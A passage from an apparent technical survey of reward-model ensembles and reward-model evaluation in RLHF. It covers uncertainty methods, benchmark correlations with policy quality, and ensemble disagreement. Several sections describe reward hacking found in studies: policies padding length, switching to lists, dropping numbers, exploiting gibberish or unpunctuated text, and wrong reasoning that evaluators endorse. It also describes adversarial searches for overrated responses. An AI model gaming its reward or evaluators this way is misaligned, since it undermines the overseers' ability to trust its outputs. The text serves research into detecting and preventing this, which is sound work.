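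Fu and colleagues acknowledge that PAR does little to improve the best policy reached during training. It mainly keeps quality high for longer, so the developer doesn't need to stop training at exactly the right time. Its effect was also smaller with GRPO, which has no value function that extreme rewards could destabilise. With Llama 3.1 8B, the final win rate under GRPO was about 62% with PAR and 52% without it, but DPO reached about 74%. With Qwen3 4B, PAR did slightly worse than the original reward, at about 81% compared with 84%.

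### Subtracting baselines inside an ensemble

Most rules for combining an ensemble's scores are also nonlinear, so baselines can change their results substantially. In the earlier example with five members, response A had a higher minimum score than response B, but B had the higher minimum when the first member scored every response to the prompt five points lower.

Suppose the members would give a baseline response scores of 0.5, 0.6, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.5 without that offset. With it, the first score is −4.5. Subtracting each member's own baseline score gives:

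| | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 | Member 4 | Member 5 | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| B | 2.5 | 2.2 | 2.5 | −0.3 | −1.4 | −1.4 |

A again has the higher minimum, whatever the first member's offset. The developer has to subtract the baseline scores before combining the members' scores. If the developer took the minimum first and then subtracted the baseline's minimum of −4.5, A would get 0.5 and B would get 2.5. This subtracts the same number from both responses' scores, so the offset would still decide the result.

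The correction also adds some noise. If a member wrongly gives the baseline response an extra point, it will score every candidate a point too low after the subtraction. If the members' own errors have the same variance on every response, subtracting the score of one baseline response doubles the expected variance between members that comes from those errors. Averaging over k baseline responses reduces the increase to 1/k, or 20% for five. With five members, that requires 25 baseline scores per prompt, computed once before training. With GRPO, each member can instead subtract its own mean score for the group, which takes no extra scoring.

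PAR's sigmoid could also be applied inside the ensemble, to each member's difference from its own baseline before averaging. This would limit how much one member could raise the reward. If one of five members overrated a response, it could raise the mean by at most 0.1 compared with scoring the response equal to the baseline. If all five did, they could raise it by at most 0.5.

### Weighting candidates by uncertainty

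In GRPO, one greatly overrated candidate affects the whole group. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* with four answers to a request for a brief, practical tip. The reward model scores a long answer full of buzzwords at 20.0 and a good, concise answer at 8.0. The group mean is 9.0, so GRPO rewards the long answer (an advantage of 1.66) and penalises the good one (−0.15).

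Their method, UARM, trains one reward model to predict a range of quantiles for each response's rating and uses the median as the reward. It needs numerical ratings, not just comparisons. On held-out ratings, the developer then calibrates how wide an interval between quantiles must be to contain the true rating 90% of the time. UARM treats the width of a response's interval as a measure of noise, and replaces the GRPO value with

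value = s²/(s² + n_i²) × (r_i − μ)/s

Here n_i² is the noise variance for response i, μ is the group mean, and s² is the variance of the group's scores minus the average noise variance. A response with a very wide interval gets a value close to zero. If noise is equal across the group, the formula gives the ordinary GRPO value times the square root of the share of variance that isn't noise. In the earlier example, where error made up 80% of the variance, this factor would be 0.45. UARM can therefore counter GRPO's tendency to magnify noise when a prompt's candidates are nearly equal.

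The formulas have two weaknesses, though. First, UARM still subtracts the ordinary mean, which includes the overrated long answer. It can shrink that answer's value to almost nothing, but the good answer still falls below the mean of 9.0 and gets a penalty. Without the long answer, the mean would be 5.3, and the good answer would be 2.7 points above it. Second, UARM calculates the noise's standard deviation by dividing the interval's full width by 1.645. For a normal distribution, it should divide half the width, so it overstates the noise variance fourfold. It would therefore give almost no weight to any prompt where noise makes up more than a quarter of the variance.

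Pan and colleagues tested how well the method predicts ratings on three datasets. For each method, they kept the half of the test responses with the lowest estimated uncertainty and measured how much of the variation in ratings the predictions explained:

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty estimate (random half) | 0.357 | 0.563 | 0.850 |
| Ensemble | 0.395 | 0.632 | 0.881 |
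| Best other method | 0.527 | 0.770 | 0.955 |
| UARM | 0.543 | 0.794 | 0.985 |

UARM scored well above the ensemble but only slightly above the best alternative. Each method selected its own half of the responses, so the scores depend on which responses were selected as well as how accurate the predictions were.

The abstract states that UARM reduces reward hacking and improves the resulting policies, but the paper reports no policy training and leaves most of that evaluation to future work. The calibration applies only to responses like those in the held-out data, and optimisation moves a policy away from them.

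## How ensembles are evaluated

A developer choosing between an ensemble and a single reward model wants to know which one produces the better policy. Training a policy against every candidate reward model takes a lot of compute, so most evaluations use tests that need less, and some of these predict policy quality poorly.

### Accuracy on held-out pairs

The test that takes the least compute measures how often the reward model gives the preferred response the higher score on held-out preference data. For an ensemble, the test uses the combined score. Eisenstein and colleagues' XL reward models averaged 71.4% accuracy on summaries and 69.2% on dialogue. With 1,000 test pairs, an accuracy of 70% has a standard error of 1.4 percentage points, which is as large as the gain from some ensembles.

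More test pairs would reduce this noise, but they would still come from the same source as the training data. If annotators favoured long answers, a reward model that learned the same bias scores higher because of it, and so does an ensemble whose members all learned it. Held-out pairs also contain few responses of the kind that optimisation produces. Eisenstein and colleagues' reward models could therefore have almost equal accuracy and still often pick different responses.

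### Accuracy on harder benchmarks

Public benchmarks use pairs from other sources. The first to become popular was *RewardBench*, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2024. It covers chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning questions, and counts a win whenever the better response gets the higher score. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among the top models, higher RewardBench scores correlated with worse results after RLHF. According to *RightDiff* (2026), the later RM-Bench targets two weaknesses that RewardBench rarely exposes: missing small differences in content and favouring an attractive style.

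*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) replaced most of the original RewardBench prompts with unpublished ones from real users. For most of the 1,865 prompts, the reward model has to score one correct response above three wrong ones, so random guessing gets 25%. Leading models scored about 20 points lower than on the original. Part of that drop comes from using four responses instead of two. A model that ranks 90% of pairs correctly would pick the right response out of four only 73% of the time if its errors on the three comparisons were independent.

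One group of questions, such as "Name a color of the rainbow", has several correct answers. A reward model gets credit on these for scoring every correct answer above every wrong one, and for keeping the gaps in score between correct answers smaller than the gap between correct and wrong ones. Most benchmarks ignore the size of these gaps, although it affects how a policy learns.

The highest score in Malik and colleagues' table is 84.1%, from an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model based on Llama 3.1. The same model gets only 66.3% on prompts with precise instructions, such as avoiding a particular letter. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reward Modeling*, a database with results for 188 models on this benchmark, does not class it as saturated. There is less room for improvement on RM-Bench, where another version of the same Skywork model averages 96.0%, according to scores reproduced in *Patterning in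 Practice* (2026). A model of the same size and series but based on Qwen 3 gets 82.6%, so the starting model matters a great deal.

### Calibration of the uncertainty

Accuracy ignores the spread of an ensemble's scores, which many developers use to penalise doubtful responses or to choose what to label next. *RewardUQ* evaluates the scores and the spread together. It gives each response an interval

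score ± β·u

where u is the estimated uncertainty, which for an ensemble is the standard deviation of the members' scores. Suppose that the Ramaphosa answer scores 1.5 with u = 0.2, and the Zuma answer scores 0.3 with u = 0.3. With β = 2, the intervals run from 1.1 to 1.9 and from −0.3 to 0.9. They don't overlap, so the preference for Ramaphosa counts as confident. The smallest and largest gaps that the intervals allow are 0.2 and 2.2, which put the probability of that preference between 55% and 90%.

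This standard is strict because the intervals separate only when the gap between the two scores exceeds 1.0. If the errors in the scores are independent, the difference has a standard deviation of 0.36, so the gap must exceed 2.8 standard deviations. Prompt offsets make the standard stricter because they widen both intervals without affecting the difference. *RewardUQ* therefore uses Eisenstein and colleagues' centring penalty for the ensembles.

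Each test pair then falls into one of four groups. A reward model tested on 100 pairs might give:

| | Confident | Not confident |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 40 | 40 |
| Wrong | 4 | 16 |

A good reward model has a high confident-and-right rate, here 40%, and a low confident-and-wrong rate, here 4%. *RewardUQ* combines them into a ranking score. With R right and W wrong predictions in total,

ranking score = (confident and right)/(R + α·W) − (confident and wrong)/(W + α·R)

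At α = 0, the score is 40/80 − 4/20 = 0.30. A less accurate model with 70 right predictions (35 confident) and 30 wrong ones (6 confident) also scores 0.30, because the score depends only on the proportions of right and wrong predictions that are confident. *RewardUQ* sets α to 0.2 so that accuracy counts as well. The first model then scores 40/84 − 4/36 = 0.37, and the second scores 0.32.

With this choice, the first model's score would rise to 80/84 − 20/36 = 0.40 if its intervals shrank to zero width, because all 100 predictions would count as confident. At 80% accuracy, marking any group of predictions as confident raises the score if more than 70% of them are right. A developer who wants warnings about bad rewards would probably set a higher threshold.

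Expected calibration error is a partial check on an ensemble's predicted probabilities. It sorts the predictions into bins and compares each bin's average with how often the labels agree. If the predictions in a bin average 77% and the labels agree 70% of the time, the bin's error is 0.07. The bins' errors are then averaged, weighted by each bin's share of the pairs. A second measure does the same for the upper and lower bounds, but counts an error only when the actual rate is above the upper bound or below the lower one. Very wide intervals reduce this second error to zero, so it should be used with a measure that rewards confidence.

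*RewardUQ* rejected training settings with a calibration error above 0.05 or a bound error above 0.01. A model with zero-width intervals could still meet both limits if its calibration error were below 0.02, because each pair enters the calculation in both orders, which makes the bound error for such intervals half the calibration error.

The experiments compared 20 small multi-layer heads, 8 LoRA adapters, 20 dropout masks and a Bayesian last layer. The base models were Qwen 3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and Skywork reward models with 0.6 to 8 billion, but LoRA and dropout were used only on models of up to 4 billion because they needed more compute. The training sets were UltraFeedback (62,000 pairs), Skywork's preferences (77,000) and the Tulu 3 preference mixture (273,000). The final test was the original RewardBench.

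The Bayesian layer had the highest ranking score in most settings but fell behind the multi-layer heads on UltraFeedback. The starting model mattered more than the method. Starting from a model already tuned for reward raised both accuracy and the confident-and-right rate. Larger models brought diminishing returns, which *RewardUQ* attributes to overconfidence. Calibration errors were typically below 0.10 and bound errors below 0.04, but multi-layer heads on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model did much worse.

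Some of the differences between methods may come from β, which was 2 for the multi-layer heads and dropout but 0.5 for the Bayesian layer. A larger β widens every interval and so lowers both confident rates.

*RewardUQ* trained no policy, to keep the noise of reinforcement learning out of its evaluation of the uncertainty estimates. However, good calibration on benchmark pairs is only weak evidence of good calibration on the responses that a policy produces after training against the same reward model.

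### Best-of-n quality

Best-of-n sampling tests a reward model on the responses that the model selects. It requires no training, and no judge if the prompts have checkable answers. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) describes how one part of PPE, the benchmark introduced in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, stores 32 responses to each of 2,555 such prompts, so a developer only has to score them.

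Malik and colleagues tested whether a reward model's RewardBench 2 score predicts its usefulness in best-of-16 sampling. They sampled responses from Tulu 3 8B SFT, a language model trained on example answers but not yet on preferences, on seven tests of mathematics, coding, factual knowledge and other skills. Across 113 reward models, the correlation between the RewardBench 2 score and the average best-of-16 result was 0.87.

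The choice of policy contributed to this result. Malik and colleagues also tried stronger models, but so many of the 16 responses were correct that the choice of reward model made little difference. The benchmark may therefore be less predictive for the policies that developers now use.

Best-of-16 sampling is also mild optimisation, moving the policy by a KL divergence of at most 1.8 nats. Eisenstein and colleagues saw scores from their larger evaluator fall only in reinforcement learning, at much higher KL divergences. A best-of-16 test therefore can't show whether an ensemble would prevent such a fall.

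### The quality of a trained policy

Malik and colleagues also ran PPO from the same starting model with each of 17 reward models and averaged each model's scores over nine tests. The starting model scored 54.1, and a version trained with DPO on similar preferences scored 60.3.

| Reward models | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine from the policy's own lineage, with matching prompts | 49.8 to 68.7 | 48.0 to 53.8 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
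| Three trained on reversed preferences | 6.1 to 42.0 | 20.8 to 49.8 | 38.0 to 56.4 |
| Two trained on different prompts | 65.6 to 66.7 | 49.2 to 50.0 | 57.0 to 58.5 |
| Three based on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.4 to 72.9 | 54.7 to 56.4 | 54.5 to 56.4 |

The reward model with the highest benchmark score, 72.9, was also the best at picking among 16 responses, but PPO with this model raised the policy's score only from 54.1 to 54.5. A reward model scoring 49.8 produced a policy that scored 60.2.

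Across all 17 reward models, the correlation between RewardBench 2 scores and PPO results is 0.72. Without the three deliberately bad models, it is −0.72. The benchmark can be used to identify a broken reward model, but among the usable ones in this experiment, the higher scores mostly went to models from the wrong lineage. Best-of-16 results were little better at predicting PPO results, with a correlation of −0.54 for the same 14 models.

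Malik and colleagues found the same pattern with RM-Bench, PPE and the original RewardBench. They recommend training one's own model with the recipe of a high-scoring reward model instead of using that reward model directly. This advice is a problem for ensembles, because the obvious way to get diverse members with little effort is to take reward models from several families. Each of the 17 runs used a single reward model, so it is unknown whether a mixed ensemble would suffer the same loss.

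For each reward model, Malik and colleagues report the best checkpoint from any point in training and across several settings. This limits what the experiment can show about overoptimisation, because a policy that peaked early and then collapsed would look as good as one that reached the same peak and stayed there.

Other work confirms that a reward model's benchmark accuracy only weakly predicts how much a language model gains from training with it. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, trained four language models with each of 13 reward models, running each pairing three times, and measured the gain with ArmoRM as the true reward. The rank correlation between accuracy and gain stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

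Their explanation is that some ranking errors don't affect training. Policy-gradient methods reinforce responses that score above the policy's average. If that average is 2.0 and the reward model gives a good response 0.5 and a worse one 1.0, training discourages both, so the wrong order hardly matters. An error can even help. In one simulation, the best response had a true reward of 1, a much more common mediocre response had 0.8, and all others had −1. The policy trained on the true reward got stuck on the mediocre response for a long time. A reward that wrongly gave the mediocre response −1 led the policy straight to the best one.

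Shang and colleagues therefore propose a harm-aware accuracy, which doesn't count a wrong ranking as an error when all the worse responses score below the policy's average. It usually predicted the gain better than ordinary accuracy, but its correlations also stayed below 0.4. A reward model could also get 100% simply by scoring every test response below the policy's average.

*R-Align* (2026) compared two language models that write out their judgements, Qwen3-14B and a specialised 32-billion-parameter judge, which had similar scores on three benchmarks. When each supervised the training of the same 8-billion-parameter policy, the reward rose steadily in both runs. The policy kept improving under Qwen3-14B, but under the specialised judge its average score on general, scientific, coding and instruction-following tests collapsed.

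*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) found that RewardBench scores were useful overall, but that a higher score did not always lead to a better policy. The reward model's vulnerability to reward hacking mattered more. A policy trained with a 7-billion-parameter reward model raised its reward by writing longer answers, while answer length stayed much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter model.

Benchmarks designed for a narrower purpose may better predict how reward models perform in best-of-n sampling and PPO. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models follow individual users' preferences, reports a significantly higher correlation with results from both methods than other benchmarks have.

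### Judges that share the reward model's errors

Measuring a policy's quality requires a judge, and a judge that shares the reward model's errors will not detect the damage they cause. Suppose that further training lowers a policy's true quality by 0.3 points while making its answers longer, and that the judge and the reward model both overrate the longer answers by 0.6 points. The judge's score for the policy would then rise by 0.3 points, while the score from a judge without that bias would fall by 0.3.

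Eisenstein and colleagues used two judges, T5-XXL, which was trained on the same preference data as the reward models, and PaLM 2, which was not. PaLM 2 compared each pair of responses eight times in each order, and the majority decided the winner. In reinforcement learning with XL reward models, the win rates from PaLM 2 fell as the KL divergence grew, showing more overoptimisation than those from T5-XXL. Eisenstein and colleagues conclude that a judge trained on the same preference data as the reward models can overestimate performance.

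PaLM 2 was not fully independent, because the policy on the dialogue task was a small PaLM 2 model. Malik and colleagues found that reward models slightly favour text from their own base model. They used reward models to rank responses from eight language models to 977 prompts. The reward models based on Tulu, Llama or Qwen each ranked their own family's responses higher than the other reward models did. This preference should mostly cancel out in a comparison between two versions of the same policy, but it could distort a comparison between policies from different families.

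Using a judge from a different family doesn't guarantee independence, since language models share a bias toward long and vague answers. Simple statistics don't require a judge. Eisenstein and colleagues tracked the length of summaries during training and found that it doubled under an ensemble, far exceeding the length of the summaries people had preferred.

### A fair test of an ensemble

An ensemble of five uses about five times the compute of one member, so outperforming a single member is a weak test. A fair test compares the ensemble with one larger reward model that uses the same total compute. For example, ten reward models of 7 billion parameters each would have to outperform a model like the 72-billion-parameter one in *Nemotron-Cascade*.

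Eisenstein and colleagues didn't set up this comparison, but their results allow an approximate one between five large models and one XL model, which did about equally well in best-of-n. Their reinforcement learning results, with the mean of a pretrain ensemble and T5-XXL as the judge, look different:

| Task and KL weight | Five large models | One XL model |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 0.01 | 2.04 | 1.73 |
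| Summaries, 0.03 | 1.85 | 1.59 |
| Summaries, 0.1 | 0.86 | 0.79 |
| Dialogue, 0.025 | 2.29 | 2.32 |
| Dialogue, 0.05 | 2.10 | 2.02 |
| Dialogue, 0.1 | 1.50 | 1.59 |

The ensemble clearly beats the single model on summaries when the KL penalty is weak, but neither is consistently ahead on dialogue. Ensembles of smaller models do much worse. On summaries with a KL weight of 0.01, an ensemble of five base models scored −0.82, while one large model with fewer total parameters scored 1.43. An ensemble seems to be worth its compute only if its members are reasonably good. This evidence is limited because the ensemble had 28% more parameters and the judge was trained on the same data as the reward models.

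A fair test also needs several seeds, both for the reward models and for policy training. If scores from repeated runs of the same method have a standard deviation of one point, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 1.4 points. Averaging five runs of each method reduces this to 0.6. The nine reward models in Malik and colleagues' first group led to policies only 1.2 points apart, so a single run of each could not have ranked them reliably.

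The judge should come from a different model family and have learned from different data. *EnGRICH* (2026) trained policies with four reward models, keeping the prompts, starting policy, settings and number of sampled responses the same so that only the reward model differed. The final evaluators were independent of all four. The paper tests single reward models, but the same design would work for ensembles.

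Finally, the results should cover a range of KL divergences. Suppose a single reward model and an ensemble both follow Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning, d·(a − b·log d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence. Both have a = 1, but b is 0.40 for the single model and 0.35 for the ensemble.

| Where the comparison is made | Single model | Ensemble | Ensemble's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
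| 4 nats | 1.45 | 1.51 | 5% |
| Each at its best point (20 and 41 nats) | 1.79 | 2.24 | 25% |
| 100 nats | 0.79 | 1.94 | 146% |

The same ensemble can look barely better than the baseline or more than twice as good, depending on where training stops. Using the same KL weight for both methods doesn't solve this, because reward models with more widely spaced scores move the policy further from its starting point.

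None of the ensemble experiments described so far meets all four conditions. Eisenstein and colleagues come closest, with 25 reward models per size and task, policies trained at up to seven KL weights, and PaLM 2 as a second judge. But they used PaLM 2 only for the XL reward models, so T5-XXL was the only judge in the comparison at roughly equal compute. Coste and colleagues plotted results against KL divergence, but the gold model that graded their policies had also labelled the training data. Ramé and colleagues' averaged model took several times as much training as a single one, and the judge was the model that had labelled the data. The school mathematics experiment in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* used known answers, which can't share a judge's biases, but it tested best-of-32 rather than a trained policy.

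## Whether disagreement reveals errors on rare inputs

A reward model can do well on all the tests described so far and still badly overrate some rare kind of response. Developers often treat a large spread in ensemble members' scores as a warning of such errors. This works only if the members make different mistakes, and in several well-documented cases of reward hacking, every member overrated the responses.

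### Rare flaws under optimisation

Suppose a policy produces a certain flawed response once in 1,000 samples, and the reward model scores it above every other response. Best-of-n then returns it whenever it appears among the n candidates, which happens with probability 1 − 0.999^n.

| Candidates | Flaw in 1 of 1,000 | Flaw in 1 of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 16 | 1.6% | 0.2% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 9.5% |
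| 10,000 | Over 99.9% | 63% |

Policy training can have a stronger effect. Suppose the flawed response makes up 0.1% of the policy's outputs before training and scores one point higher than all other responses, which score the same. If β is 0.1, the closed-form optimum multiplies the flawed response's odds by e^10, or about 22,000, which raises its share of outputs to 96%.

Ordinary testing is a poor way to rule out such a flaw. If 3,000 independent test pairs turn up no failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 0.1%, found by solving (1 − p)^3000 = 0.05 for p. The test would miss a flaw in 1 of 10,000 responses 74% of the time. Real reward models also get around 30% of test pairs wrong, so even a flaw in 1 of 1,000 responses would add only about three failures to some 900 ordinary errors. The 0.1% limit also doesn't apply to the unfamiliar responses that optimisation produces.

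The spread is attractive because it needs no labels and gives a separate warning for each response.

### How well the spread predicts error

Gleave and Irving tested the spread in two ways in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*. In the active learning experiment mentioned earlier, they used an ensemble based on a 417-million-parameter language model to help choose which comparisons of summaries to label. They repeatedly drew 16 comparisons at random and kept the one on which the members' predicted preferences varied most, until they had 4,096 labels. This rule and two others did no better than random choice.

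That result might only mean that all the comparisons were about equally useful, so the other experiment compared the ensemble's spread with its error directly. The researchers generated artificial labels with a reward model trained on the full dataset, so they knew the correct preference probability for every pair. They then ranked the pairs by the ensemble's error and by its spread. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.25 with 3 members and reached its maximum of 0.36 with 42 members, so one ranking explained at most about 13% of the variance in the other. If error and spread were jointly normal, a correlation of 0.36 would mean that, of any two pairs, the one with the larger error also had the larger spread 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The ensemble's average predictions were still well calibrated, so good calibration doesn't imply that the spread identifies the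 wrong predictions.

Gleave and Irving attributed the similarity between ensemble members to their shared pretrained model. Fine-tuning stays close to that model, so it needs little data but also keeps the members alike. They suggested pretraining several models, which Eisenstein and colleagues later did, with the gains described earlier. Gleave and Irving also warned that they had studied only summaries, and that choosing from a fixed pool of comparisons might understate the benefit of active learning.

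Later results are more favourable to using uncertainty to choose which examples to label. *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (2024) reached high performance with far fewer queries by using uncertainty estimates to choose which responses to compare. In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026), active selection clearly beat random selection when an ensemble estimated the uncertainty, but not when dropout did. *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (2025) also found that active selection beat random selection for reward models that grade each step of a solution.

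*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) has the largest reported gain. Its reward model has 100 small heads on one shared network of about 9 billion parameters. For each prompt, the current policy writes 16 responses, which form 120 pairs, and the method requests a label for the pair on which the heads' predicted preferences vary most. On a question about a sentence's sentiment, the least informative pair was "Positive" and "Positive sentiment", and the most informative was "positive" and "Neutral". With fewer than 20,000 labels, the policy matched one trained by ordinary RLHF on 200,000.

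These heads share more than Gleave and Irving's separately fine-tuned members did, so a shared pretrained model cannot fully explain the earlier failure. The results may differ because Asghari and colleagues add a fixed random network to each head, which keeps their predictions different where the data is uninformative, and because they choose among fresh responses instead of a fixed pool. But disagreement accounts for only part of the tenfold saving. The ordinary method took all its responses from the starting policy, and a version that updated continuously and chose pairs at random already did much better. A reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, rather than people, provided both the labels and the final evaluation.

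Disagreement may also be informative only when it is large. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained two reward models with different seeds and measured how their disagreement correlated with a gold model's score. The correlation was −0.05 on ordinary samples from the policy and −0.70 on responses from a policy trained to exploit one of the models. Penalising every small disagreement during training would therefore mostly add noise. However, the −0.70 comes from responses selected for large disagreement, so it doesn't show how often a policy's real errors would produce such disagreement.

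### Reward hacks that every member shared

Eisenstein and colleagues looked for ways their trained policies differed sharply from both the starting policy and the preference data. They found five, and their pretrain ensembles prevented none of them.

On the dialogue task, the share of answers in list format rose to about 50% under the ensemble and under three of its members. In the preference data, lists made up about 8% of both preferred and rejected responses, so checking whether annotators favoured lists would not have revealed the problem.

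People had slightly preferred longer summaries of Reddit posts and slightly preferred summaries that copied from the post. Training with the ensemble doubled both the length of the summaries and the longest sequence of characters they shared with the post. The summaries therefore copied more in total, though perhaps not a larger share of their text.

Training for factual accuracy made summaries shorter and removed numbers from them. A summary without numbers has fewer claims that could contradict its source, and every reward model in the ensemble rewarded leaving them out. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles helped so little on this task because there was such a simple way to get a high score. They picked out the five hacks by hand, so their results don't show what fraction of all hacks an ensemble would miss.

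*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) found the same failure on mathematics problems, where answers can be checked. It trained a policy on the combined judgements of several models. The reward rose more smoothly than with one evaluator, but late in training it kept rising while accuracy fell. The policy had learned patterns of reasoning that most evaluators endorsed even though the solutions were wrong.

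### Agreement far from the data

The table shows three responses, each scored by five members. The spread is the standard deviation.

| Situation | Scores | True quality | Error of the mean | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members disagree | 2.6, 0.4, 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.86 |
| Members agree and are right | 2.1, 1.9, 2.0, 2.2, 1.8 | 2.0 | 0 | 0.14 |
| Members agree and are wrong | 2.1, 1.9, 2.0, 2.2, 1.8 | −0.5 | 2.5 | 0.14 |

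The last two rows have identical scores, so every aggregation rule gives them the same result. The spread increases only when the ensemble members disagree, and in this example they disagree where the smaller of the two errors occurs.

Eisenstein and colleagues explain why ensemble members are likely to agree on a wrong answer after optimisation. Earlier work had found that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the decision boundary, where a model rates two options almost equally, but underestimate it far from the training data. Optimisation pushes the policy away from the boundary, into regions where all members may extrapolate the same trend.

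Suppose the training summaries have 20 to 40 words and longer ones are slightly better. Five reward models in an ensemble learn to add 0.040, 0.045, 0.050, 0.055 and 0.060 points for each word beyond 30. True quality rises with length up to 40 words, then declines.

| Length | Range of scores | Mean | Spread | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 words | 0.40 to 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.07 | 0.5 |
| 80 words | 2.00 to 3.00 | 2.50 | 0.35 | −1.0 |

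The spread grows, but at 80 words the error is ten times the spread. The longer summary still scores higher under both the minimum and the standard deviation penalty, because the mean and the spread grow in proportion. Under a variance penalty with λ = 0.5, longer summaries would keep scoring higher up to 1,030 words.

Gleave and Irving, like Asghari and colleagues, measure disagreement in preference probabilities, which can hide even this growth. The members would give a 230-word summary between a 99.97% and a 99.999% probability of beating a 30-word summary, which looks like near-perfect agreement.

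### Checks for distance and novelty

Eisenstein and colleagues therefore call for uncertainty estimates that depend explicitly on distance from the preference data. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, built one into a single pairwise reward model. They chose a pairwise model because the prompt offset makes the spread of ordinary scores ambiguous. The network turns a prompt and two candidates into a vector h, and a fixed set of random cosine functions turns h into features φ(h). The uncertainty is

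u = √(1 + λ·φ(h)ᵀΣφ(h))

As in the Bayesian last layer described earlier, the uncertainty u is small in directions that the training pairs cover. Pairs with similar vectors get similar features, and distant pairs get almost unrelated ones, so u rises for a pair unlike any in the training set. Spectral normalisation, a constraint on the network's layers, helps keep dissimilar inputs apart in h. The uncertainty was higher on two outside benchmarks than on the familiar data, and predictions were more often wrong on the more uncertain pairs.

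A novelty check can also work without a formula for uncertainty. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, train a small network to reproduce one of the reward model's internal layers on typical responses. The small network reproduces unfamiliar responses less accurately, and the method subtracts a multiple of this error from the reward. They trained the check on responses to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, then chose among 512 candidates from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model:

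| Score used for selection | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 71.5% | 8.5% | 1.7% |
| Novelty check alone | 80.3% | 11.9% | 22.1% |
| Both | 81.1% | 10.1% | 11.0% |

With the reward model alone, accuracy on GSM8K had peaked at 79.3% and then fallen to 71.5% as the number of candidates grew. On the two unfamiliar benchmarks, ignoring the reward model worked best, so the check helped there mostly by avoiding the reward model's choices. Some of the gain may come from format, since in one of the paper's examples the check demoted a wrong answer that also lacked the requested final line. Yu and colleagues found that a more powerful network reproduced the layer more accurately but made a worse check, because it was also accurate on unfamiliar responses.

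*Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) describes another single-model method, which predicts a distribution of rewards for each response. The paper reports similar benefits, including better detection of unfamiliar samples and a later start to reward hacking.

Ensemble disagreement does not always increase with distance from the training data. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) compared policies trained by DPO with different strengths of the penalty for departing from the reference model. With a stronger penalty, responses were closer to the centre of the reward model's training data, but ensemble disagreement about them was higher. Distance from the centre is a crude measure, since a response can be near the average of the data and far from every example.

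A check on single responses would probably also miss some of the hacks that Eisenstein and colleagues found. Lists made up 8% of the dialogue data, so a single list is not unusual. The policy changed how often it wrote lists, which a developer can see only by comparing whole sets of outputs. The check is more likely to catch a summary twice the normal length.

### Searching for overrated responses

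Instead of waiting for a policy to find a flaw, a developer can look for it. Bukharin and colleagues train an adversarial policy against a target reward model r₁, with a second reward model r₂ as a check. If r₁ scores a response above the starting policy's average for the prompt, the adversary's reward is

r₁ − λ·r₂

Otherwise it is r₁ minus a large constant. With λ well above 1, the adversary looks for responses that the target rates above average and the second model rates very low.

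They attacked three leading reward models and compared the adversarial responses with ordinary responses that the attacked model had scored lower. The table shows how often each judge considered the adversarial response worse.

| Target | People | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 3 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork Gemma, 27 billion parameters | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Llama-Nemotron, 70 billion | 83% | 71% | 24% |
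| Nemotron-4, 340 billion | 79% | 76% | 82% |

The Skywork model gave high scores to responses that merely repeated the prompt, the 70-billion-parameter model gave them to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and the largest model gave them to text without punctuation.

Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 such responses to the training data of an 8-billion-parameter reward model, pairing each with an ordinary response and marking it as the rejected one. After two rounds, the attack stopped working. Policies improved for two to three times as many steps before reward hacking began, although their best quality rose only slightly. The procedure took 672 GPU-hours, three times as many as ordinary RLHF. Adding more adversarial examples made the policy worse, perhaps because the examples were too similar to each other.

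The search can find only flaws that the two reward models do not share, because the adversary gets little reward for a response that both overrate. It would therefore be unlikely to find the hacks that every ensemble member overrated in Eisenstein and colleagues' study.

### New labels and stronger judges

Detecting errors that all ensemble members share requires evidence from outside the ensemble. If a policy drifts towards lists, and people compare its new answers with and without lists, their labels will show whether the lists deserve their high scores. Developers who select pairs to label by disagreement, as Asghari and colleagues do, will miss those on which all heads are confidently wrong. A random sample includes these pairs in proportion to how often the policy produces them.

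Random selection is also hard to beat on average. In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained policies of up to 7 billion parameters by DPO on fresh labels. Their active method chose the prompts on which the policy's answers were least predictable, then the pairs with the largest gap in implied reward. It gave no consistent advantage in win rate over random selection, and each round of labelling and training took about 20 times as long. It did prevent some collapses in benchmark accuracy. When a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model was trained for harmlessness, random selection lowered average accuracy by 10 to 12 points, with very large differences between runs, while active selection left it almost unchanged. They did not test selection by ensemble disagreement, and choosing large gaps favours pairs about which the policy is already confident.

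People are slow, so Xu and colleagues send uncertain pairs to a stronger language model instead. Their reward model, based on Llama 3.1 8B, decides the pairs with low u, and DeepSeek-R1 decides the rest. They compared this with sending the same number of pairs at random:

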